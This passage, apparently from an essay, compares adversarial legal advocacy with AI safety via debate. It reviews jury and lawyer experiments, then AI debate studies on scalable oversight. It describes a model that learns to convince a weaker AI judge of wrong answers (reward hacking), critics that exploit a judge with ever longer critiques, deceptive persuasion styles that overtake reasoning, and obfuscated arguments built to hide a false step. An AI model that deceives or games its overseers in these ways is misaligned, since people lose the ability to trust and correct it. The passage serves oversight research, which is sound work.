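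His objection is stronger for facts than for law. A judge is responsible for applying the law correctly whatever the lawyers say, so she is doing her job when she looks up a statute that counsel missed. If she cross-examines a witness because one party's lawyer did it badly, she comes much closer to acting as an advocate.

Questioning by the judge can also go wrong. In *The Search for Truth*, Frankel (1975) drew on nine years as a federal trial judge in New York to explain why he had come to ask fewer questions. An American judge has no investigative file and knows much less about the case than the lawyers do. A judge who asks questions may expose one side's secret and never learn of the other's, or pursue an idea that the lawyers had already investigated and dropped. Jurors also look in the questions for hints about what the judge thinks. Frankel admitted that they would usually be right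 to, since he had mostly put his penetrating questions to witnesses he thought were lying or hiding something. He now preferred to suggest lines of inquiry to the lawyers, which does little for a party who has no lawyer.

Charles Wyzanski, a trial judge whom Frankel admired, had instead become more active. In one case, the government had charged a black man with resisting an officer, in circumstances that Wyzanski found very questionable. He made it plain to the jury that he thought the wrong people had been indicted, and the jury could not agree on a verdict. The man was later convicted before another judge. Wyzanski told the story to show how much depends on who the judge is, without claiming that he had been right and his colleague wrong. That dependence is worrying if active judges are supposed to correct for differences between lawyers.

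### Inferring weakness from silence

A judge can sometimes learn from what a party fails to produce. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed how a sceptical decision-maker can treat silence as a sign of weakness. Suppose a judge knows that a manufacturer has tested its product and given it a safety score from 1 to 10. A manufacturer with a 10 will reveal it. The judge can then infer that a silent manufacturer scored 9 at most, so a manufacturer with a 9 will reveal its score too, rather than let her assume something lower. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on, until only a manufacturer with a 1 has no reason to speak. If the judge assumes the worst about a silent manufacturer, she will be right, and its opponent need not pay to find the test results.

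To hold missing evidence against a party, a judge or jury has to know that the evidence exists and that the party could have produced it. Frankel thought that courts seldom know such evidence exists, because they wait for what the parties present and often don't suspect that anything is missing. American law has long recognised that a party's ability to produce the evidence matters. In *Graves v United States* (1893), the Supreme Court said that a party's failure to call a witness counts against him if it was "peculiarly within his power" to produce that witness.

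A claimant's failure to produce evidence is a less reliable sign of a weak case when some claimants can't afford to produce it. In a hypothetical group of 100 claimants, 50 deserve to win and could each prove their case with an engineer's report, while the other 50 have no useful evidence. If 90% of the deserving claimants can afford the report, a judge who rules against everyone without evidence wrongly rejects 5 claims. If only 40% can afford it, the same rule wrongly rejects 30.

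Knowing that many claimants are poor doesn't solve the judge's problem. A silent claimant now has a 30 in 80 chance of deserving to win, far higher than the 5 in 55 chance in the richer group, but is still more likely to deserve to lose. If the judge found for all 80 silent claimants, she would correct 30 mistakes and make 50 new ones. To do better, she would have to learn which of them had a good case, which would require somebody to pay the engineer.

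The inference is safer against a party with plenty of money, and a judge who drew it only against such parties would narrow the gap between the sides. Even then, a company might be protecting a trade secret or privileged legal advice. In American criminal trials, the jury may not hold it against a defendant that he chose not to testify.

### Discounting a skilled advocate

A judge who knows that one lawyer is more persuasive could give that lawyer's arguments less weight. In the contest model, this undoes the effect of unequal effort if she knows how unequal it was. But an argument may be persuasive because the lawyer is skilled or because the client is right, and the judge sees only the combined result. When a witness becomes confused under cross-examination, the judge may not be able to tell whether the witness was lying or just nervous.

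A judge who discounts an advantage that doesn't exist does as much damage as one who ignores a real advantage. If the two sides made equal efforts but she counts one side's arguments at a third of their weight, she creates a threefold imbalance, and accuracy in the model's example falls from 75% to 70%. So when she suspects that a particular side has a threefold advantage, discounting its arguments helps only if she is right more than half the time.

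A lawyer's reputation is an unreliable guide to how much a judge should discount their arguments, because good lawyers may also have good cases. For example, a lawyer who is paid a share of the award has a strong financial reason to turn away weak claims. A judge who distrusted successful lawyers of this kind would often penalise clients for having strong claims.

Judges may also underestimate how much the lawyer matters, in which case they will see little to correct. In Posner and Yoon's survey, every group except the state trial judges thought that the type of lawyer in a criminal case, such as a public defender or an appointed private lawyer, made no significant difference to the result. Posner and Yoon suggest that judges and jurors may largely neutralise disparities by leaning towards the weaker lawyer. The Philadelphia figures on life sentences are hard to reconcile with this.

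Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, argues that courts have to decide whether defendants received fair trials without a rigorous way to measure fairness. He proposes asking members of a jury pool which verdict they would prefer, then using the relationship between those preferences and jury verdicts to estimate how likely a jury is to convict. Edwards applied the method to real criminal trials and successfully classified test cases that involved ineffective lawyers and coerced confessions. A similar survey could perhaps estimate the effect of a lawyer's skill by presenting the same evidence with better and worse advocacy. That might help an appeal court, but a trial judge has to decide how far to trust each lawyer during the trial. Jurors, who may never have seen another lawyer at work, have even less to go on, and so does a person judging a debate between two AI systems that know more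 than she does.

### What evenly matched advocates show the judge

Judges cannot reliably correct an imbalance between advocates, so it may be better to prevent one. But evenly matched advocates can still give the judge a distorted picture. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) studied what partisan lawyers look for and what they pass on. Freedman cites this experiment in defence of partisan investigation.

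In one experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in an invented case about two friends, Adams and Zemp, who had been gambling heavily together. When the two met in a tavern, Zemp knocked Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had acted in justified self-defence.

The students investigated by buying facts from the experimenters. They had five chances to buy as many as they liked. Each fact cost more points than the last, and the students believed that their leftover points would affect their pay. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Eight other law students had rated beforehand how strongly each fact favoured Adams or Zemp.

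Lind and colleagues told half the students to act as partisans for one man and made their pay depend partly on winning. They told the rest to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. Each student also learned whether the opponent was supposed to be partisan or neutral. The researchers controlled the evidence so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

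Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutral students only when the evidence was against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour and a partisan opponent, they bought an average of 27.5 facts, compared with 21.5 for neutral students in the same position. Partisans with 75% of the facts in their favour and a partisan opponent bought only 17.

Partisan students presented almost no evidence that hurt their client, while neutral students presented nearly the same mix of evidence they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both sides.

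| Advocates | Facts found that favour party A | Facts presented that favour party A |
|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | 50% | About 50% |
| Both neutral | 25% | About 25% |
| Both partisan | 50% | About 50% |
| Both partisan | 25% | 36% |
| Partisan for A, neutral opponent | 25% | 33% |
| Partisan for A, neutral opponent | 50% | 60% |
| Partisan for A, neutral opponent | 75% | 88% |

Two partisans gave the judge an accurate picture when the evidence was balanced, as the cancellation argument predicts, but made the weaker case look better than it was when the evidence was lopsided. The weaker side's extra searching explains nearly all of this distortion. A partisan on the weaker side who buys 27.5 facts, a quarter of them helpful, has about 7 to present, while an opponent who buys 17, three-quarters of them helpful, has about 13. The weaker side therefore supplies about 35% of the facts the judge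 hears, compared with 25% if both sides had bought the same number.

Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this distortion. If the first facts that investigators find happen to be unrepresentative, the losing side's extra searching helps to offset the error. But if those facts are representative, the extra searching hides how strong the better case is. The experiment cannot show which happens more often, because the researchers fixed the proportion of favourable facts and nobody decided the case. A shift from 25% to 36% might not change a civil verdict, since most of the evidence still favours the same side, but it could raise a reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

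In the pairs with only one partisan, which come closest to a mismatch, the partisan's side gained 8 to 13 percentage points whether its case was weak, balanced or strong. When both advocates were partisan, only the side with the weaker evidence gained. This gives some support to matching advocates in zeal, but it doesn't test unequal resources, because all the students could buy facts on the same terms. If the weaker side in the arithmetic above could afford only 8 facts, it would have 2 helpful ones to set against the opponent's 13, and about 14% of what the judge heard would favour it, instead of 25%.

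Partisanship also did not increase the total information the judge received. Each type of pair presented 18 to 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between the types. This weakens the claim that partisan advocates are the best way to get every relevant fact before the court.

Lind and colleagues were surprised to find that partisans passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own client when the opponent was also partisan. Freedman takes this as a sign that having an adversary encourages candour. Lind and colleagues suggest instead that students who badly wanted to win mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favoured them tended to pass on a larger share of damaging facts, which fits this explanation better than Freedman's.

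### Opposing experts

Jurors find technical evidence particularly hard to judge for themselves. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court expected the adversarial process to help, and named contrary evidence as one of the proper ways to attack expert testimony that is shaky but admissible. The argument is that if each side has an expert, the jury will learn which one to believe.

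In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008), Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors recognise flawed research. They gave mock jurors a written trial transcript and varied the quality of the research behind a defence expert's testimony. Some jurors read no reply from a prosecution expert, some read a standard reply, and others read one that addressed the defence expert's methods. Reading a reply made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general and more likely to convict, but no better at telling flawed research from sound research.

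In the contest model, this amounts to a lower merit weight. The second expert made the sides more equal, but the jurors became less willing to rely on evidence that could have shown them who was right. A defendant with a sound expert could lose much of the benefit of that testimony because the prosecution had found an expert to disagree.

Later experiments suggest that presentation matters. Angela Jones and Kovera (2015) found in *A Demonstrative Helps Opposing Expert Testimony Sensitize Jurors to the Validity of Scientific Evidence* that an opposing expert could help jurors judge the quality of research if the expert used a visual aid. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021) found in *Battling to a Draw* that a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence. This helps a defendant who left the print as much as one whom the fingerprint examiner wrongly identified.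 Some courts appoint their own expert to avoid such a stalemate.

### Frankel's criticism of the contest

Frankel thought the contest itself could keep a court from finding the truth, however well matched the advocates were. A lawyer's business is to win, if possible, without breaking the law. He argued that a considerable share of the lawyers trying cases at any time cannot win if the truth comes out. Most defendants who go to trial did more or less what the prosecution says and do not want the whole story told, and civil litigants rarely want it told either.

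He was therefore sceptical when Chief Justice Warren Burger called for better training and certification of trial lawyers. Lawyers who are better at asking questions are also better at avoiding answers that would hurt their clients. If training improves both sides equally, the judge may see a more skilful contest without being any more likely to reach the right result.

Evenly matched advocates don't help a court find the truth when both sides want to hide the same thing. If two business partners are fighting over profits that neither reported to the tax authorities, each has a reason to keep the true accounts out of court, and two excellent lawyers will probably do this better than two poor ones.

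Frankel proposed making lawyers disclose more. Unless a privilege applied, a lawyer would have to tell the court and the opponent about relevant evidence she did not plan to use. She would also have to correct untrue statements by her client or witnesses, and question witnesses to bring out the whole truth. This would especially help a poor party, who would receive evidence she could not afford to find. But a lawyer who had to disclose what she found might investigate less, and her client might tell her less. Frankel conceded that disclosure on this scale might be "visionary or outrageous, or both".

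Freedman replies that critics should have to show that some other system does better. He cites Benjamin Kaplan, who found in a 1960 study of German civil courts that the judge-dominated search for facts was "neither broad nor vigorous". He also rejects Frankel's comparison with historians and doctors, who look for facts without setting two partisans against each other. Freedman says a medical researcher can eventually discover whether a cure works, but a court can rarely be certain that its verdict was true. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but the same uncertainty makes it harder for Freedman to show that the adversary system is the most effective way to find the truth.

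Much of Freedman's defence of partisan lawyers does not depend on whether they help courts find the truth. He values them because they protect the dignity and rights of individuals, including guilty ones, against the state. Frankel shared some of this concern, and allowed that a simple preference for truth might conflict with more fundamental ideals of freedom and dignity. He later replied to Freedman that he had wanted to reform the adversary system, not abolish it.

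Freedman's best argument on accuracy is that defence lawyers can improve the evidence in later cases. He draws on the law professor John B. Mitchell's account of a community where defence lawyers in drug cases kept pointing out that the prosecution had only one police officer's uncorroborated word. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their evidence with hidden transmitters and marked money. Elsewhere, juries acquitted defendants because investigators had not checked for fingerprints. Investigators later did check in a robbery case, and the prints on the cash drawer cleared the man whom a witness had tentatively identified. Some of the earlier acquittals may have been wrong, but they led the police to collect better evidence. Defence lawyers don't need to match the prosecution's resources to have this effect, but they must be good enough for the police to expect a serious challenge.

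## Persuasive skill and the advantage of being right

A party with the weaker advocate could still win the cases she deserves to win if being right made her advocate's job much easier. Irving and colleagues make a similar assumption in their proposal for AI debate, which rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a dishonest debater needs more skill than an honest one to have an equal chance of winning. The larger the honest debater's advantage, the less it matters whether the two are evenly matched in skill.

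In the contest model, this lead is the merit weight, w, and debates between equally skilled opponents give a direct estimate of it. Against an opponent whose extra skill tripled his odds of winning, an honest debater would win 50% of her debates if w were 3, as in the earlier example, 77% if w were 10, and 29% if w were 1.2.

### What the claim assumes

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the hypothesis of Irving and colleagues as the claim that lies are easier to refute than the truth "in the limit of optimal debate", meaning when both debaters argue as well as possible. The hypothesis therefore has little bearing on debates between a brilliant liar and a mediocre opponent.

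The original proposal also allowed the judge to treat a debater's failure to refute an argument as good evidence that the argument was sound. This is often reasonable when the debaters are equally capable, because the opponent has a fair chance of finding any flaw, unless finding it would take more computation than either debater has. But a weaker opponent may simply miss the flaw.

The advantage of being right also depends on the subject of the debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy. In debates about such choices, a misleading argument may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

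### Separate ratings for right and wrong answers

In early experiments, people debated questions about a story in one or two turns, and the debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the first strong support for debate from experiments in which AI systems argued against each other.

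"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" tested debate on hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories several thousand words long. Two AI debaters read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw the debate but not the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For an AI judge, the figures were 76% and 48%.

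Khan and colleagues ran a tournament to compare 20 debaters of different skill. They made the debaters from four language models and strengthened some by having the model write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Each debater met four opponents and argued both answers to every question. The researchers then calculated Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead means 76%.

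Each debater received one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. If C is the honest debater's rating for correct answers and I is the opponent's rating for incorrect ones, then

honest debater's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more skilled debaters. Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

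This result partly supports Afrouzi's argument, which requires extra resources to help a party who is right more than one who is wrong. But a mismatch can still do harm. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a modest debater scores 50 when right and −50 when wrong, and an expert scores 300 when right and 100 when wrong. Being right adds 200 points for the expert and 100 for the modest debater, so the expert gains more from it, as in the tournament. Yet the expert still scores higher when wrong than the modest debater does when right.

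| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | Modest | 64% |
| Expert | Expert | 76% |
| Expert | Modest | 88% |
| Modest | Expert | 43% |

If each debater is right half the time, the judge is accurate about 66% of the time with the mismatched pair. Replacing the expert with a second modest debater would make the judge slightly less accurate, while replacing the modest debater with a second expert would add ten percentage points. The mismatch would hurt the modest debater, who would lose most of the debates in which she was right.

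### Where the advantage came from

Much of the honest debater's advantage in these experiments came from evidence that the judge could trust. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, AI judges became less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. When they showed the judge only the quotations, accuracy was much higher than with both quotations and arguments, so the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

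This set-up resembles a dispute over the wording of a contract, which the judge can read. The honest side may have a much smaller advantage when two people remember a conversation differently and the judge has no record of it.

Some of the advantage may also come from how companies train their models, including training them to be honest. Khan and colleagues noticed that debaters assigned the wrong answer would often concede, so the researchers had to rewrite the instructions to discourage this. A debater without honesty training might argue for a wrong answer more persuasively, and so might a lawyer who believes her client. The researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

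In their review of the human judges' mistakes, the most common cause was a weak argument by the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. The evidence was in the story, but the judges couldn't read the story and needed a competent debater to find it.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed, is the most extreme mismatch. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% with a debate, while the figures for AI judges were 54% and 76%.

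Making consultants more persuasive lowered the judge's accuracy further, because consultants with wrong answers gained more than those with right answers. In debates, the same methods raised accuracy. An opponent can therefore change whether persuasive skill helps or harms the judge, at least when the opponent has received the same improvement.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model trained to solve mathematics problems. A weaker AI judge rewarded the model for solutions that looked correct. With no opponent, the model's rewards kept rising while its true accuracy fell, because it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. The researchers then had the same model also act as a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained reliable for much longer.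 On problems outside the training set, the model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without. A model rewarded using the known answers reached 77.3%.

Preventing the later decline matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

### Judges who start with a belief

Khan and colleagues chose questions on which the judge had no prior opinion and the debaters had the only copy of the evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed both conditions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, on topics such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of their participants began with a false belief about the general topic.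 Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater argued for three short turns. Across all versions of the experiment, 507 people took part.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on the statement they were judging. Among people who dealt with a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The rise of 16 points overstates how far the judges favoured the truth. If the debates had only left people guessing, the group's accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%. Only the last 7.6 points show the judges favouring the truth. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing could not have raised its score in the same way. The debate group's 57.6% is also well below the 88% that people achieved in the earlier experiment. In this one, the debaters had no stock of verified quotations, and many of the judges had to change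 their minds to be right.

Combining several people's verdicts helped more. Taking a vote within groups who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not raise accuracy further.

The results for AI judges were mixed. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

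The researchers also gave some AI judges a false belief in their instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The advantage of being right therefore depends on the judge, even when the debaters are equally good and argue over the same statements.

### One good critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when an opponent helps, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI system proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed, so neither had to defend an answer it thought wrong. A weaker AI judge, which could see the whole problem, decided whether the solution was correct.

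The study tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. In three pairings, judges scored between 7 and 16 points higher when they heard both the proposer and the critic than when they heard only the proposer. There was no clear difference in the other two.

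In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. In more than 90% of the reviewed cases where these judges reached a correct verdict after a debate, they had done some checking of their own. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and once a critic was involved, the share of the judges' correct verdicts that included independent checking fell from 61–82% to 16–53%.

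Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also used the most capable models. But nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rebuttals changed very few verdicts. This suggests that the judge needed one independent critic who knew more than she did, rather than a long exchange between evenly matched advocates.

That conclusion may not extend to disputes in which the judge can't check the critic's claims. When a critic claims that an input breaks a program, the judge can run the program on that input. If the dispute is about a conversation between two business partners, she has to rely more on the advocates' interpretations because she can't rerun the conversation.

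### Rhetoric that works for either side

A skilled liar would pose little danger if persuasive technique helped only honest debaters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using detective stories whose culprits they knew. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both used the same facts from the story and were told not to invent any.

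The researchers began with a plain debate about each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments with one of four devices: returning to facts that had come up early, using fallacies such as a false choice between two options, adding professional-sounding jargon, or speaking at greater length. They applied each device sometimes to the honest side and sometimes to the dishonest one, and left the other side's words unchanged.

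Each of 369 people judged one debate and would get a bonus for naming the culprit. The devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise be evenly divided, a shift of that size multiplies a side's odds by about 1.4. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant.

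The average effect of such rhetoric could be smaller outside the laboratory, because Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had moved at least one AI judge in the intended direction. The longer versions also contained an extra supporting reason, which may account for some of their effect. But the effect could also be larger in practice, because nobody tailored the arguments to the individual judge, as a good trial lawyer would.

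People who correctly named the side using a rhetorical device ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting rhetoric may protect a judge from it, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in an argument they have just rejected.

Speaking first seems to have helped debaters more than being right did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of the debates in which it was right and 59% of those in which it was wrong. The order was fixed for each story, so with only four stories the difference could partly reflect which ones were harder. The researchers also made the stories difficult on purpose by choosing the innocent suspect whom readers most suspected.

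Equal ability doesn't guarantee an equal contest if the two roles differ. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as critic and problem-solver, yet in early trials the critic won almost every time. It had learned to write longer and longer critiques, which the judge favoured. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques to restore balance, and they think that without such limits debate training will probably end with a debater exploiting the judge.

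In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) had debating styles compete within a single model. They wrote 35 sets of instructions in seven styles, including reasoning, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and deception. In each of 20 rounds, they dropped the less persuasive half of the instructions in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. In one run with a small model, the instructions that won more debates also tended to produce more accurate verdicts when both debaters followed them. The correlation was 0.89, but the run had only ten questions. In another run, reasoning led for most of the rounds, but deception overtook it in the last two.

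Winning arguments can therefore inform the judge for a long time and then stop doing so. Twenty rounds are too few to show whether deception would have kept its advantage.

### Debaters of unequal ability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes its subject as games between mismatched players, but in its debate game the mismatch is between the judge and the debaters, not between the two debaters. The paper calls the player who tries to defeat supervision Houdini and the supervisor the Guard. In debate, both debaters count as Houdini and the judge is the Guard, and each match pairs one judge model with one debater model.

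More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, but more capable debaters did about as well as less capable ones. When both sides improve, their gains apparently cancel, as they do in the contest model. Khan and colleagues had found that accuracy rises when both debaters improve, but in their experiments the better debaters could also find better quotations. Neither result shows what happens when only one debater improves.

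Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between debaters of different strength and used those matches to calculate ratings, but the accuracy figures they report come from debates between identical copies of a model.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, also set unequal models against one another. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged them. Each model debated every other and argued both sides. OpenAI's GPT-o3 had a rating of about 111, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which was second with 13. The other two were below zero.

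These questions have no agreed right answers, so the experiment measures persuasive skill without the advantage of being right. The researchers first asked each model for its own view several times, in different words, and all four models were more persuasive when arguing for the view they had given. But when another AI judge compared individual arguments, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

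An advantage for sincere debaters favors the truth only to the extent that their beliefs are accurate. A debater who sincerely holds a false view would argue for it with the same extra force, and an honest but mistaken client may make a similar impression in court.

Combining the two kinds of experiment gives an estimate of the skill gap that would cancel the advantage of being right. In the rating formula, this happens when the dishonest debater's lead in skill equals the honest debater's lead from being right. Suppose a judge is right 76% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled. To cancel this advantage, a dishonest debater would need to be good enough to win 76% of debates against the same opponent on questions with no right answer, which is a lead of 200 rating points.

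GPT-o3's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 was about 98 points, which corresponds to winning 64% of such debates. The last column of the table shows how an honest debater would do against a dishonest opponent with that lead.

| Debates and judges | Accuracy with equal debaters | Merit weight | Lead that cancels it | Honest debater's chance against a 98-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 88% | 7.3 | 346 points | 81% |
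| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | 76% | 3.2 | 200 points | 64% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), people | 57.6% | 1.4 | 53 points | 44% |
| Liu and colleagues, people | About 52% | 1.1 | About 14 points | 38% |

The 52% for Liu and colleagues averages their results for the two speaking orders. On the same scale, their rhetorical devices gave an advantage of about 60 points, so those devices alone could cancel the advantage of being right in the last two rows, but not in the first two.

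These estimates are rough. Ratings from one judge and one set of questions may not apply to another, and the judge of the moral dilemmas often chose the same answer regardless of who defended it. The calculation also assumes that skill and truth have separate effects, but Khan and colleagues found that skilled debaters gain more from being right. Participants in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues started with false beliefs, which lowers the merit weight in that row.

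When the judge could rely on verified quotations and had no prior opinion, being right was a bigger advantage than the difference in skill between two leading AI models of 2025. When the evidence was ambiguous or the judge started with the wrong idea, a much smaller difference in skill could outweigh that advantage. A less skilled advocate with a good case is therefore more likely to win when the judge can check the decisive evidence than when the verdict depends on whose account sounds better.

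None of these experiments settles how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as the gap between the debaters widens. A direct test would pair the same honest debater with increasingly strong opponents and record how often the judge was right. It would also need to reverse the roles, because a stronger debater helps the judge when it is the honest one. Khan and colleagues' tournament had most of what this test needs, including known answers, debaters of many strengths and a judge who never saw the story.

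## The cost of answering a misleading argument

Equally skilled debaters can face very unequal amounts of work, because a misleading argument may take a minute to make and a month to refute. In the contest model, this makes effort more burdensome for the side that is right. If each unit of effort were ten times as burdensome for an honest debater as for her opponent, her chance of winning in the model's earlier example would fall from 75% to 23%.

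### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported on tests of AI debate in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, such as using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning later, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. But they found no remedy for dishonest debaters who made arguments containing a fatal error that the opponent had very little chance of finding, which was often possible. Researchers call an argument obfuscated when its conclusion is wrong but neither debater can feasibly find the false step.

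Suppose a debater defends a false claim with a chain of 100 steps, all of which must hold. One step is false, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, so she knows the chain contains an error. The rules let her choose one step for the judge to check. She has to guess, so she loses 99% of the time.

An honest debater could tell the judge that a misleading argument of 100 steps must contain a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps, and the judge couldn't tell which complaint was justified. Checking all 100 steps would settle the matter, but debate is supposed to spare the judge that work. Each step may also rest on 100 smaller ones, and each of those on 100 more, which would leave a million steps to check at the lowest level.

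*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't identify its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. To refute this, the opponent must name a range that does contain a factor, and there is no known efficient way to find one, a difficulty that RSA encryption depends on. In this example the judge could run the quick test too, so obfuscation is more dangerous in disputes that have no such shortcut.

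This problem did not arise in the original proof for AI debate because Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could find any flaw, however well hidden. Later researchers have looked for debate rules that work when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by making one debater write out its whole argument. They treat a task as a procedure with many small steps. Some follow mechanically from earlier ones, while others need human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

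One AI system, the proposer, carries out the procedure and records the result of every step, predicting what a human would say where the procedure calls for judgment. The other system, the critic, goes through the same procedure and names one step that it thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step and assumes that the earlier results it depends on are correct.

If the proposer was honest, any step the critic points to will pass the check. If the proposer reached the wrong conclusion, at least one step must be wrong given the steps before it, and an honest critic will find it by redoing the work. A dishonest side gains nothing from having a billion times more computing power, because it still can't make a false step pass the check or a true step fail it. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires, and the number of human judgments stays the same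 however long the procedure is.

In another version, the proposer states where the procedure stands at the halfway point instead of handing over the full record. The critic chooses the half it disputes, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The critic knows which half to choose because it has carried out the procedure too.

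Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the method to train an AI system that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but paying experts to read every draft in full would be far too expensive. If a critic pointed out the doubtful passage, a human would have to read only a few sentences.

In this protocol, each debater must have enough computing power to carry out the whole procedure and must be able to predict human judgments very accurately, but it doesn't matter how much more power its opponent has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that they may be assuming too much about how well AI systems can predict people. After training, the critic's ability matters even more, because no human takes part and the user trusts the proposer's answer unless the critic objects.

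The protocol also assumes that a person could, with enough time, check the whole argument. But an AI system may reach its answer by a short route that no human can follow. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version that humans could check may be far too long for the system to write out. The debaters would then have to explore the long version by splitting claims into parts, which makes obfuscation possible again.

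Human raters don't all give the same answer, and the protocol allows for this. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study, predicting that three-quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of raters whether they see a clear flaw, and the proposer wins if the share who do is close enough to three-quarters.

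The proof requires that if the chance of a human "yes" to any question shifts by one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" shifts by no more than K points. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of K and does not depend on the length of the procedure. Even when K is 1, however, settling one objection takes about 20 million answers with the constants in the published proof. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how the number of answers grows than to how many would be needed in practice.

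### Prover-estimator debate

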